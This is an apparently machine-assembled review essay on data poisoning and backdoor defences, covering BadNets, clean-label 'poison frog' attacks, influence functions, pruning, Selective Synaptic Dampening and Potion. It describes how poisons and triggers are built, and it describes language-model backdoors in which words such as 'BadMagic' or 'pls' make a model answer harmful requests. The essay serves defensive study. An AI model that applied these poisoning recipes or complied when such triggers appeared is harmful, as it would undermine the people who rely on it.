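# Can defences against data poisoning work without changing the parameters that matter most to the poison?

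## Data poisoning, high-impact parameters and coresets

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves in a way an attacker wants. It works because few developers can check everything they train on. Large training sets come from web scraping, public repositories and outside vendors, and an attacker can reach them without breaking into anything. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker could leave doctored images online and wait for a data-collection bot to pick them up.

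Any harm that poison does to a trained network must lie in the network's parameters. If it lies in only a few of them, it seems a defence would have to change those. Some defences, however, may leave the parameters close to their poisoned values, and whether these defences can restore normal behaviour is disputed.

### From training data to parameter values

The numbers in question are the network's parameters. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network (a neuron) drives another; the rest are biases, which shift the level at which a neuron begins to respond. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions lie from the correct labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on hidden behaviour in networks, write the aim as finding

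θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training input, zᵢ its label and F_θ the network with parameters θ. Nobody solves this exactly for a deep network. Developers use stochastic gradient descent instead: take a small batch of examples, compute the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), move every parameter a small step the opposite way, and repeat. Each example in the batch contributes its own gradient to the step, and a poisoned example counts for as much as any other.

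How far can one example move the result? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give an approximation from robust statistics. If training on n examples has settled at θ̂, one further example z shifts the parameters by about

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The factor 1/n makes the effect of an ordinary example very small, so an attacker exploits the other two factors. An example that the model gets badly wrong tends to have a large gradient, and H⁻¹ magnifies any push along a direction in which the loss is almost flat because the rest of the data hardly constrain it. The derivation assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks do not have. Even so,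 Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in test loss in a small convolutional network that had not finished training.

Koh and Liang then turned the formula into an attack. They retrained only the top layer of a network on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Targeting those 591 one at a time, they could flip the prediction on 57% of them by altering a single training image in a way no viewer would notice. Altering two training images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The training set was small and most of the network was frozen, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder with more training examples.

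### What attackers want

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by goal. An untargeted attack aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. For example, an attacker might relabel some spam as legitimate mail so that a filter trained on this data lets more spam through. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Steinhardt and others in which an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. Ordinary testing reveals a drop of that size.

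A targeted attack aims to change a model's output on one chosen input without reducing its general accuracy. For example, it might make a face-recognition system mistake the person in a particular photograph for somebody else. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector to read a stop sign as a speed limit when it had a sticker on it. With triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

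In the simplest attacks the poisoned examples carry false labels, and a careful human reviewer could catch them. A clean-label poison has a correct label, so inspecting labels does not reveal it. Shafahi and colleagues build one by solving

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the target image, b is an innocent "base" image from another class, and f(x) is the network's internal description of x at its next-to-last layer. The second term keeps the poison p looking like b. The first drags it towards t in the network's own features. Suppose b is a dog and t a fish. A reviewer sees a dog and labels it a dog, correctly, but inside the network the picture lies next to the fish. When the developer retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes swings round to put the poison on the dog side, and the nearby fish goes with it.

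Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, with a new target each time and one poison per run. Every run succeeded, and test accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. They attribute this success to the retrained layer having 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit whatever examples it was given. When they trained all layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisons to reach success rates of up to 60%.

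### The poisoned solution and the clean solution

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes the outcome of poisoning as the parameters that minimise the training loss on the clean and malicious examples together. These parameters are the poisoned solution, θ_p. The clean solution, θ_c, is what the same training would reach without the poisons. Calling either one "the" solution is slightly misleading, because stochastic gradient descent starts from random values and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data end at different parameters. A defender sees θ_c only in experiments.

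A low training loss does not show that a model is free of poisoning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes an attack in which the attacker first picks "decoy parameters" with low training error and high test error, then computes poisoned points that lead training to those parameters.

Researchers therefore use two numbers to judge a model by its behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. If an attack targets a single input, researchers repeat it with different targets and count the share of attacks that succeed. If an attack is untargeted, the fall in clean accuracy measures the damage. Judging a defence requires both numbers, because a model reduced to guessing would also have a low attack success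 rate. Definitions of attack success rate vary a little. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses the definition above for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses, and reports 97.8% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. For a traffic-sign backdoor that only has to cause some error, it uses one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

### High-impact parameters

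A high-impact parameter is one whose change strongly alters the model's output on a stated set of inputs. The usual way to estimate this is through gradients. For a set of inputs S, a common form of the importance of parameter j is

I_j(S) = average over x in S of (∂L(x, θ) / ∂θ_j)²

or the same expression with the network's output in place of the loss L. The square matters. At the end of training the positive and negative gradients on the training set nearly cancel, so a plain average would make every parameter look unimportant.

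The choice between loss and output matters too, and more for poisons than for other data. Once a model predicts an example's label with near-total confidence, the gradient of the loss on that example is close to zero, however much the prediction depends on a given weight. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, observe that a model's uncertainty about poisoned examples drops quickly during training, so these examples tend to reach that state early. Both versions of the measure also describe only the effect of a tiny change to a weight, and can mislead about a large one, such as setting the weight to zero.

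A parameter's importance is always relative to some S. For example, a neuron might output h = max(0, u·x + b) and add v·h to the score of the attacker's class. On clean inputs, u·x + b is negative, so h is 0 and so are the derivatives of the score with respect to u, b and v. Any gradient-based measure on clean data therefore gives these parameters zero importance. If adding the trigger to the picture raises h to 5, the score rises by 5v, and the same parameters determine the answer.

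Liu and colleagues recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer of backdoored networks and found some that were dormant on clean inputs but active on triggered ones. They then deleted neurons, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. This is good evidence that a backdoor can use parameters that clean data leave idle. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor is confined to a few of them, because the success rate fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted, and many of those responded to neither kind of input.

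An attacker can also avoid this separation. Liu and colleagues built a second attack that forces clean and backdoor behaviour onto the same neurons, and it evaded deletion. The attack in *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) also survived, with clean accuracy falling considerably more than the attack success rate at every level of deletion.

Which parameters a poison changes depends on which ones training can update. In the dog-and-fish experiment, only the last layer could change, and one poison rotated its decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. When every layer was trainable, Shafahi and colleagues found that the boundary barely moved, so a defender who examined only the last layer would have found very little. The early layers had changed how they extracted features, so the poison no longer looked like the target at the last layer.

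### Coresets

A coreset is a small subset of the data, often with a weight on each example, that represents the whole. Coresets were developed to save computation in clustering and similar problems, and they are used in deep learning for the same reason. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, used them to speed up a computationally intensive kind of training, not to defend against poisoned data. Training ran two to three times faster, with a slight loss of accuracy.

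Many methods for neural networks choose the subset so that its weighted gradient matches the gradient on the full data. If the match is good, each training step goes where the full data would have sent it. For convex losses and bounded parameters, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that after T steps of suitable size the best loss reached exceeds the optimum by at most

Δσ/√T + (Δ/T) · Σₜ Γₜ

where Δ bounds the distance from the optimal parameters, σ bounds the steepness of the loss and Γₜ is the mismatch between the two gradients at step t. The first term shrinks with longer training. The second shrinks only if the coreset is faithful.

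If the full data contain poisons, a coreset that perfectly reproduces their gradient also reproduces the poisons' contribution, and so leads towards the poisoned solution. A coreset becomes a defence only when the selection rule favours clean examples over poisoned ones. Zhao and Wressnegger, for instance, keep the examples the model stays uncertain about for longest and train a fresh model on those.

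### When a defence acts

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and classifies the defences by the stage at which they intervene. Before training, a defender can filter the data. The usual method, described in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), is to give every example an anomaly score, such as its distance from the centre of the data, and discard those above a threshold. This can miss poisons because they need not be outliers, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* shows that they need not have high loss either.

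During training, the defender can watch how the model responds to each example and use that to choose which examples to train on, as coreset defences do. After training, the defender can only repair the model, whether by pruning it, fine-tuning it (training it further on data believed to be clean), or applying corrective unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the effect of bad data, often when only some of the bad examples are known. Of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% propose defences that act after training and 33% propose defences that act during it, while few propose filtering the data beforehand.

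Defenders often cannot choose the stage at which they act. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which deals with language models, distinguishes a defender who trains the model, and so controls the data and procedure, from one who receives a finished model and can read its parameters. The recipient has to start from θ_p, while the trainer can retrain. Other defences, such as those listed in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), screen inputs once the model is in use, but screening alone does not change the parameters.

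### What "near the poisoned solution" can mean

Let θ_d be the parameters that a defence returns. To say that θ_d is near θ_p may mean any of four things:

- **Small distance:** the length of the vector θ_d − θ_p is small.
- **Few changed parameters:** most entries of θ_d equal those of θ_p, though the rest may differ a lot.
- **Same loss basin:** both lie in one region of low loss, with no ridge of higher loss between them.
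- **Similar behaviour:** the two models give similar outputs on a stated set of inputs.

The distance a model's parameters move does not determine how many of them change or how much the model's behaviour changes. Moving one weight by 1 covers the same Euclidean distance as moving a million weights by 0.001 each. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move the parameters a long way while leaving every output unchanged. Almost by definition, a small change to a high-impact parameter can transform behaviour.

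A backdoored model usually performs its ordinary task well, so a successful repair should keep its behaviour similar on clean inputs and change it on inputs that contain the trigger.

In these terms, the question is whether a defence can return a θ_d that matches θ_c in clean accuracy and attack success rate while keeping the parameters with the highest importance on the attacked inputs at, or close to, their values in θ_p.

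One view is that a defence must change the parameters that matter most to the poison, because the poison acts through only a small set of parameters. The defence could, for instance, dampen the weights that matter far more to the poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. A rival view is that the effect is spread over so much of the network that no such small set exists, and changing a few parameters will not remove it. Advocates of data selection argue that a model trained only on clean examples never acquires the damage, so its parameters need no repair.

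## The view that a defence must change a few parameters

Any repair of a poisoned model has to change some of its parameters, and a simple argument favours changing those with the highest importance on triggered inputs. For a small change Δθ, the score of the attacker's class on a triggered input x changes by about

Δf(x) ≈ Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) · Δθⱼ

Suppose a small group of parameters accounts for 99% of the sum of squared gradients on x. If a defence leaves this group unchanged, the shortest move that lowers the score by a given amount is ten times as long as it would be if every parameter could change. (If the group's share is p, the length grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − p).) A longer move through the rest of the network is more likely to spoil ordinary predictions. This argument covers only small changes and a single input. It also depends on a few parameters dominating the gradient, which has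 to be tested by experiment.

Researchers have acted on this idea since at least 2018, when Liu and colleagues introduced fine-pruning, which combines deleting dormant neurons with fine-tuning. Dormancy is only an indirect sign that a neuron is part of a backdoor, and later methods searched for the backdoor's own neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them, including adversarial neuron pruning (2021), adversarial weight masking (2022) and reconstructive neuron pruning (2023). These methods learn a mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each channel (the group of weights that computes one feature across the image). A channel whose number is 0 is removed from the network. In a comparison that Dunnett and colleagues ran in 2024, however, the newer pruning methods rarely improved consistently on fine-pruning.

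### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Better evidence comes from Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method that edits individual weights. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup devised it to delete private data from trained models, and Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested it against poisoning in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They consider a developer who has already trained a model and then inspects a random sample of the data, finding a representative part of the manipulated examples but missing the rest. SSD was the only method they compared that removed a backdoor when the developer knew a small part of the poison.

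Let F be the known bad examples and D the training data that the developer keeps. SSD has three steps:

1. For every parameter j, compute its importance on each set, I_j(F) and I_j(D), as the average squared gradient of the loss. (These averages are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix.)
2. Form the importance ratio r_j = I_j(F) / I_j(D), and select the parameters for which r_j exceeds a threshold τ.
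3. Multiply each selected parameter by min(λ / r_j, 1), where λ sets the strength of the dampening, and leave the others as they are.

With λ = 1 and τ = 50, for example, a weight with a ratio of 800 shrinks to 1/800 of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 40 does not change. Dividing by I_j(D) protects weights that matter to everything the network does. A weight in the first layer may matter a lot to the poisons, but if it matters as much to ordinary images, its ratio is close to 1.

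The poisons that nobody has found are still in D, but they do little to protect the backdoor because they contribute little to an average over the whole data set. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 images carry poison and the developer knows 50 of them. The other 450 make up 0.9% of D. If all the poisoned images use a weight equally and no clean image uses it, its ratio would be about 110, which is still high. SSD also does no further training, so the network cannot relearn the trigger from the hidden poisons.

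### A backdoor and a confusion between two classes

Goel and colleagues tested SSD on two kinds of bad data. In the first, the attack from *BadNets*, they turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right corner and relabelled the image as class zero. In the second, which they call interclass confusion, they took two classes and swapped the labels of half the images in each. They used cats and dogs in CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and maples and oaks in CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes. They manipulated 1% of the training images, except for the cats and dogs, where they needed 10% to see a clear effect.

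They then ran each method with a tenth of the bad images identified, then two tenths, and so on up to all of them. They mainly measured accuracy against the true labels on unseen images from the affected group, such as new images with the trigger. High accuracy is harder to achieve than a low attack success rate, because a model that labels a triggered frog a truck instead of an aeroplane avoids the attacker's chosen label but is still wrong.

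On the backdoor, SSD restored this accuracy when the developer knew only 10% of the poisons. Retraining from scratch without the known poisons brought no improvement until the developer knew at least 80% of them. At 80%, the 100 poisoned images left among nearly 50,000 were enough to plant the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the data, and on a set of lymph node scans.

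The comparison with retraining is the best argument for the view. The retrained network started from random values, yet it acquired the same backdoor. The dampened network lost the backdoor even though every weight below the threshold kept its exact poisoned value. So changing only selected weights can remove a backdoor, while a model far from the original poisoned solution can still have it. SSD was also faster, taking 1.8 minutes on average compared with 50 for retraining.

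However, the repair lowered accuracy on images without the trigger by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR100, from 73.8%. The result also depended heavily on tuning, and only certain settings removed the backdoor. Goel and colleagues tried ten thresholds with five dampening strengths each and kept the best combination every time, giving equal weight to accuracy on validation data and the share of known poisons whose classification changed.

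SSD never improved on the untreated model for interclass confusion, even when given every mislabelled image, whereas retraining improved steadily as more of those images were identified. Goel and colleagues suspected that the backdoor depends on a few weights and the confusion on many, so they plotted the importance ratio of every parameter. A few weights had far higher ratios than the rest for the backdoor, up to 800, while no ratio reached 200 for the confusion.

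The difference has a plausible explanation. All the poisoned images share one feature, the white patch, and the network only has to learn a link from that patch to class zero. A defender can weaken the link without changing how the network classifies frogs or trucks. Mislabelled cats share no such feature. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that a network has to memorise each of them separately to reproduce its wrong label, so nothing that a defence learns from the known ones carries over to the others. The damage also affects the features that the network needs to tell cats from dogs, and shrinking the weights behind those features cannot produce a better boundary.

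Goel and colleagues regard the plot as confirming their hypothesis, which seems a little strong. The plot covers one backdoor and one kind of mislabelling, and the two may differ in amount as well as in kind, since on CIFAR10 the mislabelling involved ten times as many images. Bad images that stay in D raise I_j(D) and so lower the ratio, whatever the mechanism. SSD's success on the backdoor is better evidence than the plot, because it comes from changing the weights and observing the result. Neither test included a clean-label attack or an attack on a single chosen image, such as the one in which a dog image makes the network misread a fish. Those attacks have no trigger, and they may not leave a few weights with extreme ratios as the backdoor did.

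### Potion: better estimates and a stopping rule

Schoepf and colleagues attribute SSD's large loss of accuracy to the division in step 2. Many weights have an estimated importance on D close to zero, and these estimates are noisy. If a weight that the network needs is estimated at 0.0001 when the true value is 0.01, its ratio is a hundred times too large and SSD shrinks the weight by mistake. More accurate estimates would take a lot of computation, so *Potion* makes extreme values rarer instead.

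It starts from a variant of SSD that measures importance on the network's output f(x; θ) and so needs neither the labels nor the loss. The variant averages the size of the gradient of the squared length of the output, ‖f‖². *Potion* drops the square:

Ω_j = average over x of |∂‖f(x; θ)‖ / ∂θⱼ|

By the chain rule, the derivative of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the derivative of ‖f‖, so squaring the norm weights each input's contribution by the size of its output. A few inputs with large outputs can then dominate the average. In a simulation with random outputs, Schoepf and colleagues found that squaring the norm, cubing it or taking its square root each produced a heavier tail of extreme importances than using the norm itself.

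The second change is to how the threshold τ is chosen. A developer wants to lower τ enough to remove the backdoor without hurting ordinary accuracy, but can't reliably measure either. The total amount of poison is unknown, and accuracy on D is misleading because D contains hidden poisons with false labels, so a successful repair makes the model "wrong" on all of them. *Potion* therefore uses only the share of known poisons that the model still assigns to their poisoned labels. It starts with a high threshold, which selects few weights, and lowers it in steps until that share falls below 20% of its starting value.

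The search does not aim for 0% because, with ten classes, about a tenth of the poisoned images already belonged to class zero. Their labels are correct, so making the model reject them requires damaging it. In tests on CIFAR10, stopping points below about 10% damaged the model, while a stopping point of 50% or more could end the search with part of the backdoor still in place.

The search also gives an idea of how many parameters "a few" can mean. It sets τ at percentile p of the importance ratios, where

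p = 100 − log(1 + 100s)

and s starts at 25 times the known poisons' share of the data and grows by 10% at each step. With 50 known poisons in 50,000 images, and taking the logarithm as natural, the first step selects about 1.3% of the weights and the thirtieth step after that about 3.8%. Searches on CIFAR10 with the original SSD measure took more than 30 steps on average. These are small fractions, but in a network with millions of weights they amount to tens of thousands of changes or more, and not to a handful of outliers.

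Schoepf and colleagues repeated the backdoor tests on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the images poisoned and between 10% and 100% of the poison known. "Poison healed" is accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of what a model trained without poison achieves. It therefore includes triggered images that the model already classified correctly.

| Method | Poison healed | Mean accuracy loss on clean images |
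|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.24% | none |
| Retraining without the known poisons | 40.68% | none |
| SSD, tuned as in Goel and colleagues | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| SSD with *Potion*'s search | 87.52% | 3.76% |
| Output-based variant with the search | 92.49% | 2.62% |
| *Potion* in full | 93.72% | 1.41% |

Both changes helped, which means that much of the damage SSD did was avoidable and came from choosing the wrong weights or too many of them. On CIFAR10 with 500 poisons, a full search took 11 seconds on average and retraining took 141. With a single known poison, *Potion* still healed 68%, though results varied widely between settings. When the developer knew every poison, retraining did clearly better, with 99.99% against *Potion*'s 94.50%.

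The method did less well when the trigger was harder to separate from the picture. Schoepf and colleagues moved to a vision transformer, a different type of network, and to Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. *Potion* healed 97% of the poison when the trigger was the white patch and 98% when it was a patch in a random corner, but 81% when it was a faint pattern of waves across the whole image. They suggest that the wave poison is more deeply entangled with the image. In the hardest case they tried, the wave poison on the full ImageNet data with its thousand classes, the small edit had little advantage over retraining. *Potion* healed 68% of the poison, compared with 65% for retraining and 44% for no defence.

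### Finding the parameters without known poisons

SSD and *Potion* need at least one known poison. Often a defender has none, only a suspect model and some clean data. Dunnett and colleagues look for the backdoor by learning two masks together, one that should delete it and an inverse that should keep it and delete the normal skill instead. For each channel they learn a pruning value a and a sharing value s, and compute

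m = σ(k(a − ½)) + s · σ(k(½ − a))

m̄ = σ(k(½ − a)) + s · σ(k(a − ½))

where m is the mask, m̄ its inverse, and σ(k·) a smooth switch from 0 to 1 that k makes steeper. If s is close to 1, both masks keep the channel, because both tasks need it. If s is close to 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other deletes it.

The first stage finds masks such that m preserves the model's answers on clean images and m̄ destroys them. The method then alternates between two steps. The first step searches for a change to each clean image that makes the full model and the inverse-masked model give the same wrong answer. The inverse mask has removed channels needed for normal recognition, so such a change tends to work through the backdoor and can substitute for the unknown trigger. The second step adjusts the masks so that the pruned model answers correctly on the changed images.

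Dunnett and colleagues ran 288 tests, combining eight attacks, four types of convolutional network, three data sets and three levels of poisoning. The median attack success rate after pruning was 4.2% with 100 clean images per class and 5.6% with only two. After fine-pruning, the rates were 12.4% and 29.5% respectively. The other five pruning methods left between 16.7% and 80.6% even with 100 images per class, so most attempts to find the responsible channels have been much less successful than one would expect from the idea behind them.

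In these tests the attack also tended to fail more completely when more of the artificial triggers pointed to the attacker's class, which fits the claim that the inverse mask had isolated the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by a median of 6.5% with 100 images per class and 17.3% with two. In a smaller trial on vision transformers, pruning reduced the success rates of two attacks to at most 6.9%, but left that of a third, whose trigger differs from image to image, at 67% or more.

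Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, extend the approach to language models. The backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In two backdoored models, they found that fragments of a trigger often worked too. In one model, "BadMagic" succeeded on 70% of harmful requests and "Bad" alone on 34%. They also found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity in the middle layers more like its activity on harmless requests.

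Their defence uses the second finding to search for a trigger. It starts from three exclamation marks and swaps tokens (the units of text a language model processes) one at a time, looking for a string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. It keeps the string if the model then complies often enough. Next, it compares each neuron's average activity with and without the string, and marks neurons whose positive activity rises enough in both absolute and relative terms. In parts of the network where activity can also be negative, it also marks neurons with a large change of sign. Finally, it multiplies the marked neurons' weights by a factor between 0 and 1.

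Li and colleagues tested this on six open models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 712 harmful requests that were not used in the search. They report that changing 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% relative to its starting level and preserved an average of 97% of normal performance. A relative cut of 95% would reduce a success rate of 70% to 3.5%. This is the most striking figure in favour of the view, but some of the marked neurons may govern refusals in general rather than belong to the backdoor. The search adapts a known technique for finding strings that defeat the safety training of ordinary models, and any such string would pass the test for a trigger.

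Another criterion for choosing parameters uses the shape of the loss. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, begin with the update

θ_new ≈ θ − H⁻¹ · ∇L_forget

where H is the Hessian of the training loss and L_forget rewards the corrected labels and penalises the false ones. As in Koh and Liang's formula, H⁻¹ magnifies changes along flat directions of the loss. If a developer can afford to update only part of the network, the argument runs, it should be the part with the smallest diagonal entries in H.

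The experiments support this view only weakly. Malekmohammadi and colleagues gave false labels to 2,500 of 50,000 CIFAR10 images, then corrected the model with a single update to one layer. With the false labels spread over all classes, test accuracy reached 86.7%, compared with 85.2% when they updated the last layer instead and 84.0% when they fine-tuned the whole network on the retained data. With 5,000 false labels the order was the same, and their method beat updating the last layer by 1.3 points. These tests did not include a backdoor, and the update changed a whole layer rather than a small set of weights.

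The paper is also inconsistent about which layer to change. The derivation and a test on handwritten digits favour the layer with the smallest Hessian entries, but the abstract and the description of the experiments specify the one with the largest. The gains over changing the last layer suggest that the choice of parameters matters, even for the mislabelling that SSD could not repair. But the developer in these tests knew every false label and its correction, which made the task much easier.

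### Why a successful small edit does not settle the matter

These results are strong evidence that changing a small share of the parameters can disable some backdoors, but they don't show that the poison altered only those parameters. For example, the earlier neuron with output h = max(0, u·x + b) adds v·h to the attacker's score when the trigger appears. Setting v to zero removes this contribution, even though training on the poisons may have changed u and b as well as v, along with many weights in earlier layers that help to detect the trigger. The importance ratio doesn't measure how much the poison changed the parameters, because it describes only the poisoned model and doesn't compare it with the clean solution.

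In federated learning, many clients train copies of a model and a server combines their updates. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) removes the influence of malicious clients by setting selected weights to zero. The researchers observe that updates from honest and malicious clients overlap, and that removing the malicious clients' largest weights does not give satisfactory results. Their method instead removes large weights on which the two groups differ most, but only in certain layers, to keep the model stable. It then trains the model for a few more rounds. The weights worth removing are therefore only some of those the attackers influenced.

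The results also don't show that other repairs fail. In the tests by Dunnett and colleagues, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM left a median attack success rate of 3.3% with 100 clean images per class, with no median loss of clean accuracy. Their own pruning method did worse on both measures. With two images per class, all three fine-tuning methods they tried suppressed the attack at least slightly better than pruning, though pruning returned more of the triggered images to their correct class. Fine-tuning may succeed by changing the same high-impact weights along with many others, so these results suggest that pruning isn't the only effective method but don't settle whether those weights have to change.

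In principle, a defence need not change the parameters that matter most to the poison. Suppose the network has a second neuron that stays silent on both clean and triggered images, so every gradient-based measure gives its parameters zero importance. The defence can give this neuron the same incoming weights u and bias b as the first, set its outgoing weight to the attacker's class to −v, and set its other outgoing weights to zero. When the trigger appears, the first neuron adds v·h to the attacker's score and the second subtracts the same amount. Both stay silent on clean images. This removes the backdoor but leaves u, b and v in the first neuron at their poisoned values.

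This repair requires large changes to the second neuron, as the arithmetic at the start of the section suggests, and building it by hand requires first finding the neuron that detects the trigger. It shows that a defence does not logically have to change the high-impact weights. Whether it has to in practice depends on what training does when those weights cannot move. An experimenter could test this by freezing the weights with the highest ratios, training the rest on clean data and measuring both accuracies. The comparisons by Goel and colleagues and Schoepf and colleagues do not include that test.

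## The view that the poison's effect is spread out

Ordinary training does not force a poison into a few parameters. Each poisoned example contributes a gradient for almost every weight, and the loss does not depend on how many weights are used to detect the trigger. Training can also adapt features that the network already has, in which case the weights behind the backdoor also process clean inputs. On this view, selective editing has done well largely because researchers have tested it on small fixed patches, which a network can easily learn separately from everything else.

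*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that removal methods often assume the poison's effect is concentrated, but several attacks do not fit this assumption. *CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor in two transformers that classify rows of a table. Fine-pruning up to 90% of the neurons in their feed-forward layers removed the backdoor from one transformer on small two-class tasks, but not on larger data sets. Attack success stayed high in the other transformer. The paper suggests that harder data sets involve more neurons. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) also tests fine-pruning, and finds that clean accuracy and attack success both stay high across a wide range of pruning levels and then collapse together. If the backdoor had dormant neurons of its own, attack success should have fallen first.

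Pruning failures like these are weak evidence on their own that a backdoor is spread out, because a pruning rule can also miss a local one. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attacker who, instead of poisoning data, edits weights to write a backdoor directly into dormant neurons. Even in that case, according to the paper, a neuron's low impact on ordinary tasks makes it a candidate for pruning but does not establish that any particular rule will remove the backdoor. A more informative test compares the backdoor with an ability that is almost certainly spread across many parameters.

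### Refusal and sentiment backdoors

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on backdoors in six open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, a trigger such as the word "pls" makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In others, the trigger makes its answers strongly negative in tone. The researchers reasoned that general knowledge comes from long training on varied text, so it rests on many overlapping pathways, while a backdoor comes from a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. They therefore expected that deleting parts of the network would destroy the backdoor before the general knowledge.

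The researchers deleted parts of the model in five ways: whole attention heads (the components that move information between words), whole feed-forward layers, the smallest weights in the entire network, the smallest weights within each layer, and weights at random. They tested each method at 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% deletion, with 0% as the intact model. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

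The hypothesis held for refusal backdoors. Deleting half the attention heads cut average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of their original level. The hypothesis failed for sentiment backdoors, where the same deletions cut attack success from 46% to about 26% and MMLU from 0.58 to about 0.44.

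The difference between the loss of general knowledge and the loss of attack success is smaller than it looks. The models lost about 40% of their general knowledge, measured as the score above random guessing. The sentiment attack lost about 43% of its success, and the refusal attack lost between 52% and 67%. Some of the refusal attack's larger drop may come from damaged models giving poor answers, because that attack counts as successful only if the model produces the harmful content.

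At 90% deletion, the sentiment attack's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. But a model that scores at chance probably writes broken text, and the language model that judged its tone may have called such text negative with or without the trigger. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often the judge called responses negative when the prompt had no trigger.

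None of the five methods uses any information about the backdoor. Deleting half the weights at random, for example, removes about half of the backdoor's weights whether it has a hundred or a million. The test therefore compares how well two abilities survive damage, but it doesn't show whether a small set of decisive weights exists.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained backdoors while penalising any change in the model's outputs, or in the activity of the first half of its layers, on ordinary prompts. Sentiment backdoors usually survived, with average success of 68% on triggered prompts and 3% on others, excluding the runs on one larger model, which collapsed. Refusal backdoors mostly failed to form, reaching about 9% compared with 39% without the penalty. So the sentiment backdoor, which had looked more widespread under pruning, was easier to keep apart from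 ordinary behaviour. The number of components a backdoor uses is different from how far it overlaps with normal processing, and a repair that must preserve clean accuracy depends heavily on that overlap.

### A trigger made of timing

Clean-label attacks give a direct reason to expect overlap. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) attacked spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and fire when it crosses a threshold. The data come from cameras that record each change in brightness as a separate event. The attacker squeezes all the events in some training recordings of the target class into a short burst, without changing the label or the total number of events at each pixel. With this trigger or a similar one, attack success reached 100% in five of the six combinations of network and data set.

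The researchers then pruned the least active neurons in the layer before the output until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. The attack's success rate did not change in three of the six networks. In the other three it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but the two larger falls varied so much between training runs that they may be due to chance.

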